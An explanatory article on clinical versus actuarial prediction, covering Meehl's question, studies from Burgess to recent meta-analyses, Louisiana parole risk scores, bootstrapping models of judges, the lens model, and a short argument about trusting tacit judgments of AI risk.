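# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the claim to expert judgment that cannot be put into words

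## Meehl's question and the claim to know more than one can say

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a long-running question in psychology about how to turn the facts of a case into a forecast. An experienced person can judge the facts, or a clerk can apply a fixed rule to them, such as a formula or a table of past results. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have since compared the two methods in predicting school grades, bankruptcies, psychiatric diagnoses and much else. More broadly, their findings bear on how far to trust people who say they can see how something will turn out but cannot fully explain how.

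### Two prisoners with the same score

In 2021 the Louisiana parole board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who had been sentenced in 2012 to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun. TIGER, the state's computerised risk score, put him at moderate risk of reoffending. His warden praised his efforts against addiction, a board member wondered whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar criminal history, and he too had taken classes and had a clean disciplinary record. His hearing was approaching in 2024 when a new law restricted hearings to prisoners with a low-risk score. Officials wrote to Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, that he no longer qualified, and the hearing never took place. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported both cases in 2025. A year later, Webster, Maldonado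 and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the parole board as having lost most of its power to an algorithm.

Allen had stayed sober, held a job as a truck driver and kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years when the reporters spoke to him. That outcome is compatible with a moderate score, so it doesn't show that the board recognized something the score left out. Experts whom ProPublica consulted explained that a tool of this kind might predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. If those were the odds in Allen's group, a board that chose someone at random would have had a 60 percent chance of choosing a person who would not reoffend. A single success or failure can't show whether the board had insight or luck. Finding out requires comparing the board's forecasts with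 the score's over many cases.

Whoever decides a case in the meantime has to choose between the two methods when they disagree, which happens in a sizable share of cases in most settings. The common response that sensible people use both methods does not remove that choice. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer it with the example of an applicant to dental school. An equation predicts that the applicant will do well, the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that the applicant will do poorly, and the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

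### Three terms

Clinical judgment means combining information in one's head, by a process that nobody has fully specified. The word "clinical" comes from Meehl's profession, but the term also applies outside clinics. A parole board or a loan officer judges clinically when they think a case over and reach a view. Mechanical prediction combines information by a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. Actuarial prediction, also called statistical prediction, is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on recorded outcomes of past cases.

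Not every mechanical rule is actuarial. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives the example of a tax credit, where a fixed threshold determines who qualifies and past outcomes need not be considered. The oldest parole study in the literature has both a mechanical and an actuarial part. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of a large number of Illinois parolees, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Adding the points is mechanical. Burgess then checked which men had offended again. Of the 68 with at least 16 favourable points, one had; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 had. Using those rates to predict whether the next prisoner with 17 points will offend again is actuarial.

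### Gathering information and combining it

An expert making a prediction first gathers cues, which are pieces of information that help to predict, such as test scores or symptoms, and then combines them. Meehl's question concerns only the second step. Experts may be indispensable for the first, since it can take training to notice that a patient is withdrawn. Once somebody has written that observation down, a formula can use it. One early scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the psychoanalytic sense. Psychiatrists supplied the impressions, and the scale combined the items using fixed weights.

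A person can notice what matters in a case and still fail to combine it into an accurate prediction. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts a study that Meehl discussed in 1954, in which skilled case readers read first interviews with clients and rated a number of fairly complex factors. In 47 new cases, a crude index built from these ratings had a correlation of .52 with the criterion, a later rating of the client's progress (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The readers also made overall forecasts from the same interviews. Those forecasts had no validity, meaning they did not correlate with the criterion, and the readers did not agree with one another.

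In the Louisiana dispute, most of the critics' objections to TIGER concern the gathering of information. The score draws on the crimes committed, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, but not on anything a prisoner has done to reform while inside. The board that freed Allen had heard about the classes and had the warden's word. The board's decision and the score were therefore based on different facts, and a better rule could simply include conduct in prison.

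Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe research on parole in Pennsylvania in which an interviewer with access to the staff reports saw each prisoner and rated, among other things, the risk of future crime. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of its 743 final decisions. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, by breaking the terms of parole, absconding or facing new charges. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail, with a highest validity of .06. A rule with three cues (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) reached .22, which is also weak. The comparison puts the interviewers at some disadvantage, because the researchers could follow only prisoners who had been released, and those the interviewers considered the worst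 prospects mostly stayed in prison. Even so, meeting the prisoners gave the interviewers no visible advantage, although they also had the background facts and their ratings were correlated with those facts.

The line between gathering information and combining it is not always clear. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression, such as a "gestalt characteristic" of a biopsy slide, is one more input for the formula or already an act of clinical integration. They admit that the answer is less obvious than it looks, since nearly every input to a statistical model has already passed through some human processing. A hunch that an expert cannot explain can therefore go into a formula like any other cue, weighted by how well such hunches have predicted outcomes in the past.

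### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl set two main conditions for comparing clinicians with a statistical rule. Both must have the same information, and the rule must be tested on cases that were not used to build it.

Researchers have often broken the condition of equal information, nearly always by giving the expert more. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians had everything the formula had and something more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. If experts do no better than the formula even with extra information, the imbalance cannot explain their failure to beat it. But if they do better, nobody can tell whether they combined the evidence better or merely had more of it. In one such case, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severity of illness. Dawes and colleagues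 point out that the examination may have revealed valid signs that the score lacked, and that a revised version, APACHE-III, later did better than such judgments in predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

Experts must also make predictions for the same cases as the formula. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians could then skip the hard cases.

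The condition about new cases guards against a rule that has memorised accidents. Give a statistician enough cues and few enough cases, and some combination of cues will fit the outcomes by chance alone. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which means testing the rule on cases that nobody used to build it. The index built from the case readers' ratings had a correlation of .62 with the outcome in the cases that produced it, and the .52 in new cases is the honest figure. Where no new cases are to hand, a standard correction estimates the loss. Let R² be the share of the variation in outcomes that the rule accounts for in its own sample, k the number of cues and n the number of cases. Chance alone would be expected to produce an R² of k/(n − 1), and the corrected value is

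R²(corrected) = (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1)).

If a rule with 10 cues accounts for 30 per cent of the variation among 51 people, chance alone would account for 10/50, or 20 per cent. The corrected figure is therefore (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 12.5 per cent. With 1,001 people, it would be about 29 per cent. A third safeguard is to give every cue equal weight, as Burgess did, so that very little has to be fitted to the data.

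Experts need cross-validation as much as formulas do, though people ask for it less often. Meehl warned in 1954 that the best performer in a group of forecasters might be only the luckiest of several more or less equal guessers, and that finding out would take a study over time. Grove and Meehl likewise demanded that clinicians who believe the general findings don't apply to them keep a record of their predictions and show it.

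As Recht reads Meehl, the question is also limited to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended problems.

### Things we know and cannot tell

Clinicians who distrusted formulas often felt they were responding to something in the patient that no list of variables contained. The best-known defence of such knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." People who can ride a bicycle know how to keep their balance but may have no idea, or a mistaken one, of how they do it.

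Polanyi explains this by saying that we can be aware of something either by attending to it or by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on features they could not list; any description they gave would fit millions of other people. Attending to the parts tends to disrupt our grasp of the whole. If you say the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, it loses its meaning. Polanyi says medical diagnosis works the same way, so a student who has learned the symptoms from a textbook still has to learn to apply that knowledge at the bedside.

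Experiments gave the idea some support. In one, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables preceded the shock, they picked the wrong ones.

Polanyi and Meehl are less opposed than they may seem. In each of Polanyi's convincing examples, something other than the knower's confidence shows that the knowledge is real: the cyclist stays upright, the expected shock arrives, the friend answers to the name. Meehl asked for the same kind of check. He allowed that a clinician might detect patterns that the statistical methods of the time could not, but added that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." Being unable to explain a judgment counts neither for nor against it.

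A judgment is tacit if the person making it cannot fully state its grounds. Claims to tacit judgment vary in strength. Some experts cannot name the cues they respond to, as with the shock syllables. Others can name the cues but cannot state how they weigh them. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the Louisiana board, told ProPublica that the disciplinary record, self-improvement programmes and the views of the warden and the victims had counted. Marabella did not give a formula for weighing a good record against a victim's objection, and perhaps could not have. Still others could state both the cues and the weights but have never done so.

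These claims call for different tests. If an expert cannot name the cues, nobody can give a formula the same information, so Meehl's condition of equal information cannot be met. The expert's forecasts can still be scored against outcomes or used as a cue in a rule. Meehl's comparison was designed for experts who can name the cues but not the weights, since a rule can use the same cues and its predictions can be compared with the expert's. Reasons that somebody could write down but has not are hardly tacit, and the remedy is to write them down and let other people look for mistakes. People can also be wrong about which of these positions they are in. The subjects in the shock experiment did name syllables when asked, and Polanyi's cyclist may offer a confident but false theory of balance, so a fluent list of reasons does not prove that those reasons produced the judgment.

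Polanyi grants that explicit inference can replace some tacit knowledge, as when motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill. But he thinks such analysis is always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of coordinating them. That knack is the ability to combine, which is where Meehl's comparisons test expert insight.

### The argument about AI risk

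One can use this research to build an argument about AI risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss.

1. Experts in many fields claimed insight that no rule captures.
2. When researchers tested the insight, it rarely added accuracy.
3. Tacit judgments about AI risk are claims of the same kind.
4. So they deserve less trust than their holders give them.

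Step 2 rests on a large body of research, which Grove and Meehl put at 136 studies in 1996. The philosophers Bishop and Trout reach a conclusion like step 4, but stronger, about experts in general. They conclude that in high-stakes judgments it would often be better if experts ignored most of the evidence, and sometimes better still if they deferred to a formula simple enough for a clever child to work out. Step 4 is weaker because it gives a judgment less weight but still some, and it doesn't support the opposite view. If someone's unexplained conviction that the danger is great turns out to be poor evidence, that doesn't show the danger is small, and an unexplained conviction that all will be well can be given less weight for the same reason.

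AI risk raises the question because there is no record of past cases from which to build an actuarial table, and both those who think the danger is grave and those who think it is slight rely partly on overall judgments they cannot fully put into words. Step 3 is the disputed step because a parole interviewer forecasts a kind of event that happens every week, and a forecast of something unprecedented may not be the same kind of claim.

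## What the comparisons of experts and formulas found

Ernest Burgess's 1928 study is the earliest known comparison of experts with a formula. Burgess, a sociologist, scored Illinois parolees on 21 facts and predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable points. Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases.

Recht gives the results for two of the psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the score. Predictions of failure were right less often, at 30 percent for one psychiatrist and 51 percent for both the other and the score. The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided.

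Later accounts of the study differ. Meehl's 1954 book put the sample at 1,000 men, and Recht repeats that number. Grove and Meehl correct it to 3,000 and suggest that the error arose because 1,000 men came from each of three prisons. They also say that there were three psychiatrists, who predicted success slightly more accurately than the score did and failure much less accurately. In both accounts, adding up points was competitive with the judgment of trained specialists who had access to the same 21 facts. Overfitting can't explain much of this result, because Burgess chose even the list of facts in advance.

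### Meehl's twenty studies

By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons. In one of them, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with notes from a preliminary interview, tests of personality and vocational interests, further aptitude tests, and an eight-page form on matters such as siblings, hobbies and the books at home. They then interviewed each student themselves. The equation was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men, where it accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

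The gap was much wider in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy, which used the 30-item scale made up largely of psychiatrists' impressions. Wittman compared the scale's forecasts with those the psychiatric staff made at a conference before treatment. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the staff about 45 percent. The staff also judged the outcomes, so any influence from their own forecasts would have favoured them. The scale had no advantage from weights fitted to these patients, because Wittman had set its weights by judgment from earlier research.

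The clinicians did not clearly win in any of the 20 or so studies. Meehl at first credited them with one win, but in 1955 the psychologist McNemar pointed out that the study's statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. In a 1955 address, *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl described the results as "strong confirmation" of what theory had suggested. The studies were few and uneven in quality, and the book caused enough anxiety among clinicians to set off a wave of new ones.

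Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies in 1966, classifying each by how the researchers had gathered the information and how they had combined it. Mechanical combination did better however the information had been gathered. In a study of Hodgkin's disease by Einhorn (1972), which Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features they thought relevant and gave each slide an overall severity rating. The disease was still fatal at the time. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. Like the case readers in Meehl's book, the pathologists had lost useful information when they formed their overall judgments.

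### Goldberg's rule

Meehl also chose a task in which simple addition ought to fail. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, is a long questionnaire that yields a profile of scores on separate scales. Psychologists who used it believed that telling psychosis (broadly, losing touch with reality) from neurosis (milder disorders such as chronic anxiety) required reading the whole profile, because the meaning of a high score on one scale could depend on the others. If they were right, a formula that only added and subtracted scores would miss much of what a skilled reader could see. Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. About half had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists then rated every profile.

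Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, analysed the ratings in 1965. The psychologists were right about 62 percent of the patients on average, and the best of them about 67 percent. Tossing a coin would have given about 50. A rule with three additions and two subtractions reached 70 percent:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures attempts to make a good impression. The other scales are named paranoia (Pa), schizophrenia (Sc), hysteria (Hy) and psychasthenia (Pt), an old term for obsessive worry. The rule adds the first three scores and subtracts the last two. A total of 45 or more is classed as psychosis and a lower one as neurosis. Someone who scores 50 on L, 70 on Pa, 75 on Sc, 65 on Hy and 70 on Pt has a total of 60 and is classed as psychotic. Goldberg had tried a very large number of formulas, so the best one may have done well partly by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain much of the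 result, because there were 861 patients and the rule has no fitted weights.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the same ratings to build formulas that modeled the judges, and also reported how accurate the judges and the rule had been in each setting. The figures below are correlations with the diagnosis.

| Setting | Patients | Average judge | Best judge | Goldberg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
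| A | 92 | .43 | .56 | .39 |
| B | 77 | .16 | .32 | .45 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .45 | .42 |
| D | 42 | .15 | .43 | .46 |
| E | 181 | .20 | .34 | .27 |
| F | 166 | .20 | .33 | .42 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .55 | .56 |
| All | 861 | .28 | .39 | .44 |

In setting A, the rule was less accurate than the average judge, and in A, C and E it was less accurate than the best judge. But the best judge differed from setting to setting, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to follow. Averaging all 29 judges' ratings raised the overall correlation to .35, which was still lower than the rule's.

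Goldberg lists only settings B, D and E as uncontaminated, meaning that the staff who made the original diagnosis had not relied on the test. In those three, the average judge's correlation was at most .20, while the rule's ranged from .27 to .46. The judges did best in A and G, where they may have been partly agreeing with the staff's reading of the same profile.

Goldberg and Leonard Rorer tested whether a lack of practice with clear feedback explained the psychologists' results. They gave judges further profiles and let them check the correct diagnosis after each one. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges had reached the rule's 70 percent. They fell short even when they could see the rule's answer.

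### Counting 136 studies

A single study might favour one method by chance. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) is the standard count of the studies comparing the two, and Grove and Meehl had summarised that count four years earlier. Grove and colleagues looked for studies in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical forecast. The forecasters ranged from novices to medical specialists, and the mechanical methods from a cut-off on a single score to early artificial intelligence programs.

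The search produced 136 studies and 617 comparisons. The researchers used only the median difference between the two methods from each study, so a study with many formulas, such as Goldberg's, did not outweigh the others. They left out studies that reported no significant difference between the methods but gave no accuracy figures. Most of those would presumably have counted as ties, so the final tally may understate how often experts and formulas perform about equally well.

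Some studies reported percentages of correct predictions and others reported correlations, so the researchers converted everything to a common scale. They counted a study as a clear win if the two methods were at least 0.1 apart on that scale. For a percentage, the conversion takes the arcsine of the square root of the proportion correct. A clinician with 50 percent correct and a formula with 60 percent are just far enough apart:

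arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.10

To count as the winner, a method had to be about ten percentage points better in the middle of the scale, but only about five points better near the ends, where the conversion stretches small differences. The gap between 90 and 95 percent, for example, converts to about 0.10, as does the gap between correlations of .50 and .57. Recht describes the threshold as roughly five percentage points, which is right only near the ends.

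By this standard, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. The 1996 summary had given 64, 64 and 8. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. Meehl overstated the result a little in a 1996 preface, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, by putting the clinicians' share at "not more than 5 percent", when 8 out of 136 is nearly 6 percent.

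Grove and Meehl say it seemed fair to credit the 65 ties to the statistical side because formulas usually cost less. That is a sensible reason to use a formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. A tie also doesn't show that the expert saw nothing the formula missed, since two equally accurate methods can go wrong on different cases. The clear wins are stronger evidence. Formulas won about eight times as often as experts, but each side should have won about equally often if they were equally good overall and only chance separated them in particular studies.

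Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians did not cluster in any field or profession. In seven of them the clinicians had more information than the formula, which may explain those results, and chance could also account for some of the eight.

### What made a difference

Experience and years of professional training had little or no effect on how clinicians fared against the formula. This fits Goldberg's practice experiment, and it is a problem for anyone who accepts the general result but expects senior clinicians to be exceptions. Extra information did not reliably help the clinicians either.

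The formula's advantage was larger when the clinicians' information included a clinical interview, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. An interview may still yield ratings worth putting into a formula.

The kind of formula mattered somewhat. Rules that weighted each cue based on data did best, and rules that simply added raw scores did less well. Nearly all of the advantage of formulas that allowed one cue to change the meaning of another came from Goldberg's study. Without it, the difference was about two percentage points. So the complex patterns that clinicians believed they could detect added little, even when a formula took them into account.

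### Later reviews

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, focused on mental health practitioners and statistical rules. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and concluded that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous group of studies, the advantage was 13 percent. According to Recht, statistical methods did better in 52 percent of those comparisons, clinicians did better in 10 percent, and the two were about level in the remaining 38 percent. Clinicians did slightly better here than in the larger count, but the overall pattern is the same.

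*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered 17 studies of hiring and university admissions, with 25 separate samples. As far as possible, it compared experts and formulas that used the same information. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of .44 with the outcome, compared with .28 for the experts' predictions. The correlations for grades were .58 for formulas and .48 for experts. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, there was no real difference (.47 and .46). Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30 percent of applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system when people combine the information themselves instead of using a formula.

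The size of the formulas' advantage depends partly on the correction for overfitting, because most of the formulas had weights fitted to the same people whose performance they predicted. Under the strictest correction, which estimates how those weights would perform with a new group of applicants, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse. Experts did better in some individual samples. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. As in most other cases where clinicians did better, the faculty had a piece of information that the formula lacked.

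Experts and formulas perform most similarly in medical diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules, covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, doctors and rules missed a similar proportion of the people who had the disease. The rules missed fewer in two comparisons, but only by diagnosing more healthy people as ill, and missed more in the other eight. Sanders and colleagues think such differences probably arise because doctors and rules use different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but produces more false alarms, so which method is preferable depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

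Doubts about the quality of research on predicting violence and other crime prompted a new review, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021). It examined nine earlier reviews of studies that compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgment. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. According to the 2021 review, many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for judgments of risk. But a parole board may release someone for reasons unrelated to a forecast, such as the fairness of the sentence.

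Members of the same team then carried out a stricter analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that compared tools with judgments directly. Across 31 such studies, covering 45,673 judgments of risk, the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held across different populations and settings, and after the researchers had allowed for flaws in the studies. The older research had many weaknesses, but these do not seem to have produced the tools' advantage.

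Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write that in hiring and education, mechanical combination "matches or outperforms" holistic combination. The same description fits the research as a whole, though formulas do not always win. Close to half of the studies in the largest count were ties, clinicians clearly won a few, and in medical diagnosis neither side has a general advantage. All of these results are averages over many cases, and Recht argues that scoring by averages does much to determine which side wins. Still, a tie is disappointing for an expert who claims to see more than a formula can capture. Most of the experts had expected to do better than a short sum, and they often had extra information.

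### Whether the contests were fair to clinicians

Robert Holt, an American psychologist and long-standing defender of clinical methods, argued from 1958 onwards that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. The people who built the formulas had studied the outcome they wanted to predict, picked relevant cues and learned from earlier cases how much weight to give each one. The clinicians often had to predict something they had never studied, from information they had not chosen, with no earlier results to learn from. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction. He argued that a fair comparison would test "sophisticated" clinical prediction, in which clinicians prepare in the same way as the statisticians and then make the final judgment themselves.

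The objection has some force against Goldberg's study, in which psychologists had only a row of test scores for patients they had never met. It has much less against Sarbin's, in which counsellors interviewed the students and already had a thick file on each. In the hiring studies, too, the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formulas. Lack of practice is also a weak explanation, because experience made little difference across the 136 studies and Goldberg's judges were still less accurate than the rule after 4,000 judgments with feedback.

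Better preparation would also help the formula, since a statistician can add any useful new cue that the clinicians discover. Besides, Wittman's psychiatrists and the Pennsylvania parole interviewers made their forecasts as part of their ordinary work. If those forecasts were naive in Holt's sense, then the judgment their patients and prisoners depended on was naive too.

Research on sexual offenders comes fairly close to the comparison that Holt wanted. In structured professional judgment, assessors work through a set list of risk factors and then reach their own conclusion. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (2009), which combined 577 findings from 79 samples, compared this method with actuarial scores and with unaided judgment. The results for structured judgment varied, but on average it was more accurate than unaided judgment and less accurate than actuarial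 scores. Holt was right that preparation improves clinical judgment, but in this field the improvement was not enough to match the actuarial scores.

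## Why a simple formula can beat the expert it copies

In many comparisons of experts and formulas, the people who built the formula had learned from earlier outcomes and the experts had not, which was much of Holt's complaint. In 1970 Goldberg removed that advantage. For each of the 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 test profiles, he fitted a formula to the psychologist's own ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on.

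### Copying the judge

Goldberg used regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 11 test scales that came closest to one psychologist's ratings. The weights are a model of the judge. To apply it, a clerk multiplies a new patient's scores by the weights and adds up the results. Researchers call this bootstrapping, a word that statisticians also use for an unrelated technique.

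The idea is older than Meehl's book. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested using such formulas to work out what was in a corn judge's mind.

The average model had a validity of .31, compared with .28 for the average psychologist. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, and three of the other four matched their psychologist to two decimal places. The largest gain was .07 and the largest loss .01. These improvements are small, but they required no information beyond what the psychologists had already supplied. They also held up on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, the model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86 percent of the comparisons. When he fitted them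 to only 86 profiles, the model was still more accurate in 72 percent.

Wiggins and Kohen (1971) found the same thing when 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from ten facts about each. Each of the 80 predicted less accurately than the model that copied them. The average validity was .33 for the students' own predictions and .50 for the models'.

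Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A clinician gets bored, tired or ill, and may rate the same profile differently on another day. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula removes it, but also loses anything the clinician knows that a weighted sum can't express. The formula is more accurate than the clinician if removing the inconsistency improves accuracy more than losing that knowledge reduces it.

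### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as looking at an outcome through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The cues are related to the outcome on one side and to the judgment on the other, so a researcher can fit a weighted sum of the same cues to each. Each fit leaves a remainder, the part that the weighted sum does not reproduce. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put the relation between the two sides into this form:

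r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The symbols are all correlations:

- r is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best fits them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues by simple addition. The e stands for environment.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best fits them, which is the model of the judge. It measures how closely the judge sticks to one set of weights. The s stands for subject.
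- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the same relative weights as the best formula does.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders.

The equation holds exactly because a remainder from a regression is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues. Judgments and outcomes can therefore agree only through their weighted sums or through their remainders. When both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). The covariance of each pair is its correlation multiplied by its two standard deviations, and the two covariances add up to r.

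A clinician's feel for patterns would show up in C. Suppose a skilled reader knows that the meaning of a high score on the schizophrenia scale depends on whether the anxiety score is also high. No weighted sum of the two scores can express that. The reader's ratings will therefore differ from the model of the reader in some cases. If the reader is right, the diagnoses will differ from the best weighted sum in those same cases, and C will be above zero. If the reader's ratings differ from the model because of tiredness or a mistaken theory, C will be close to zero.

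A model of the judge keeps the weights and discards the remainder, so its validity is G·Re. It is therefore more accurate than the judge by

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The term before the minus sign is the accuracy judges lose by departing from their own weights, and the term after it is the accuracy they gain when they depart from them for good reasons.

If a judge has G = 0.9, Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8, the model of that judge has a validity of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The judge's own weighted sum contributes 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 to the judge's validity. The two square roots are about 0.71 and 0.60, and their product is about 0.43, so the judge's validity is about 0.504 + 0.43C. To match the model, the judge needs a C of 0.126/0.43, or about 0.29. With a C of 0.05, the judge's validity is only about 0.53.

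For Goldberg's average psychologist, the values were G = .68, Re = .46, Rs = .77 and C = .08. Applying their own weights inconsistently lowered the psychologists' validity by about .07, and what they knew beyond those weights raised it by a little under .05. They did have some knowledge of the kind they claimed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

Results differed across the seven hospitals and clinics. In setting E, C was .19, and the average psychologist (.20) was clearly ahead of the average model (.13). Agreement with the staff's own reading of the test can't explain this result, because E was one of the three uncontaminated settings. In D, another of the three, C was −.16, so the departures made the ratings worse. That figure is shaky because D had only 42 patients, but it is hard to rely on a skill that helps in one setting and hurts in another.

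Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also reduces scatter, since one person's lapse tends to cancel another's. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35, and a model of them reached only .33, so copying did not help here. Rs had risen to .89 and C to .13. The psychologists seem to have shared a little real knowledge of patterns that each one's own scatter had partly hidden. Averaging kept that knowledge and removed much of the scatter, which is why Goldberg thought it generally more powerful than copying, though it requires every judge to rate every case.

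### How large C is in practice

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 works written over five decades. These covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) Their averages look like this:

| Judges | Tasks | G | Re | Rs | C | Judge's validity (r) | Model's validity (G·Re) |
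|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .55 | .64 |
| Novices | 200 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .56 | .67 |
| Some training | 29 | .84 | .72 | .85 | .09 | .59 | .61 |
| Experts | 27 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .49 | .51 |

The average consistency of .80 is the same as in the worked example, and the average C of .05 is far below the .29 that the judge needed in that example. Across all the tasks, replacing people with formulas that copied them would have made the predictions noticeably better.

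We can learn little about experts from that average, because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises that gave no chance to show clinical insight. Novices learned to predict an invented quantity from two or three cues. Many of the experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero, which was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data.

The 27 tasks with experts are more relevant, and their results support the experts' case better. C averaged .17, and the model's advantage nearly disappeared. According to the equation, using the experts' averages, inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about .09, and departures from their own weights raised it by about .06. The experts were also no more accurate than the novices, although they may have faced harder tasks, since Re was lower.

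The higher C among experts could mean that they combined the cues in valid ways that a weighted sum can't reproduce, or that they used information the researchers had not recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth found some evidence for the second explanation. C averaged .13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and .03 in tasks where the experimenter gave them the values. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that judges in the first kind of task used information missing from the formula. That would be a real advantage for experts, but in gathering information rather than combining it.

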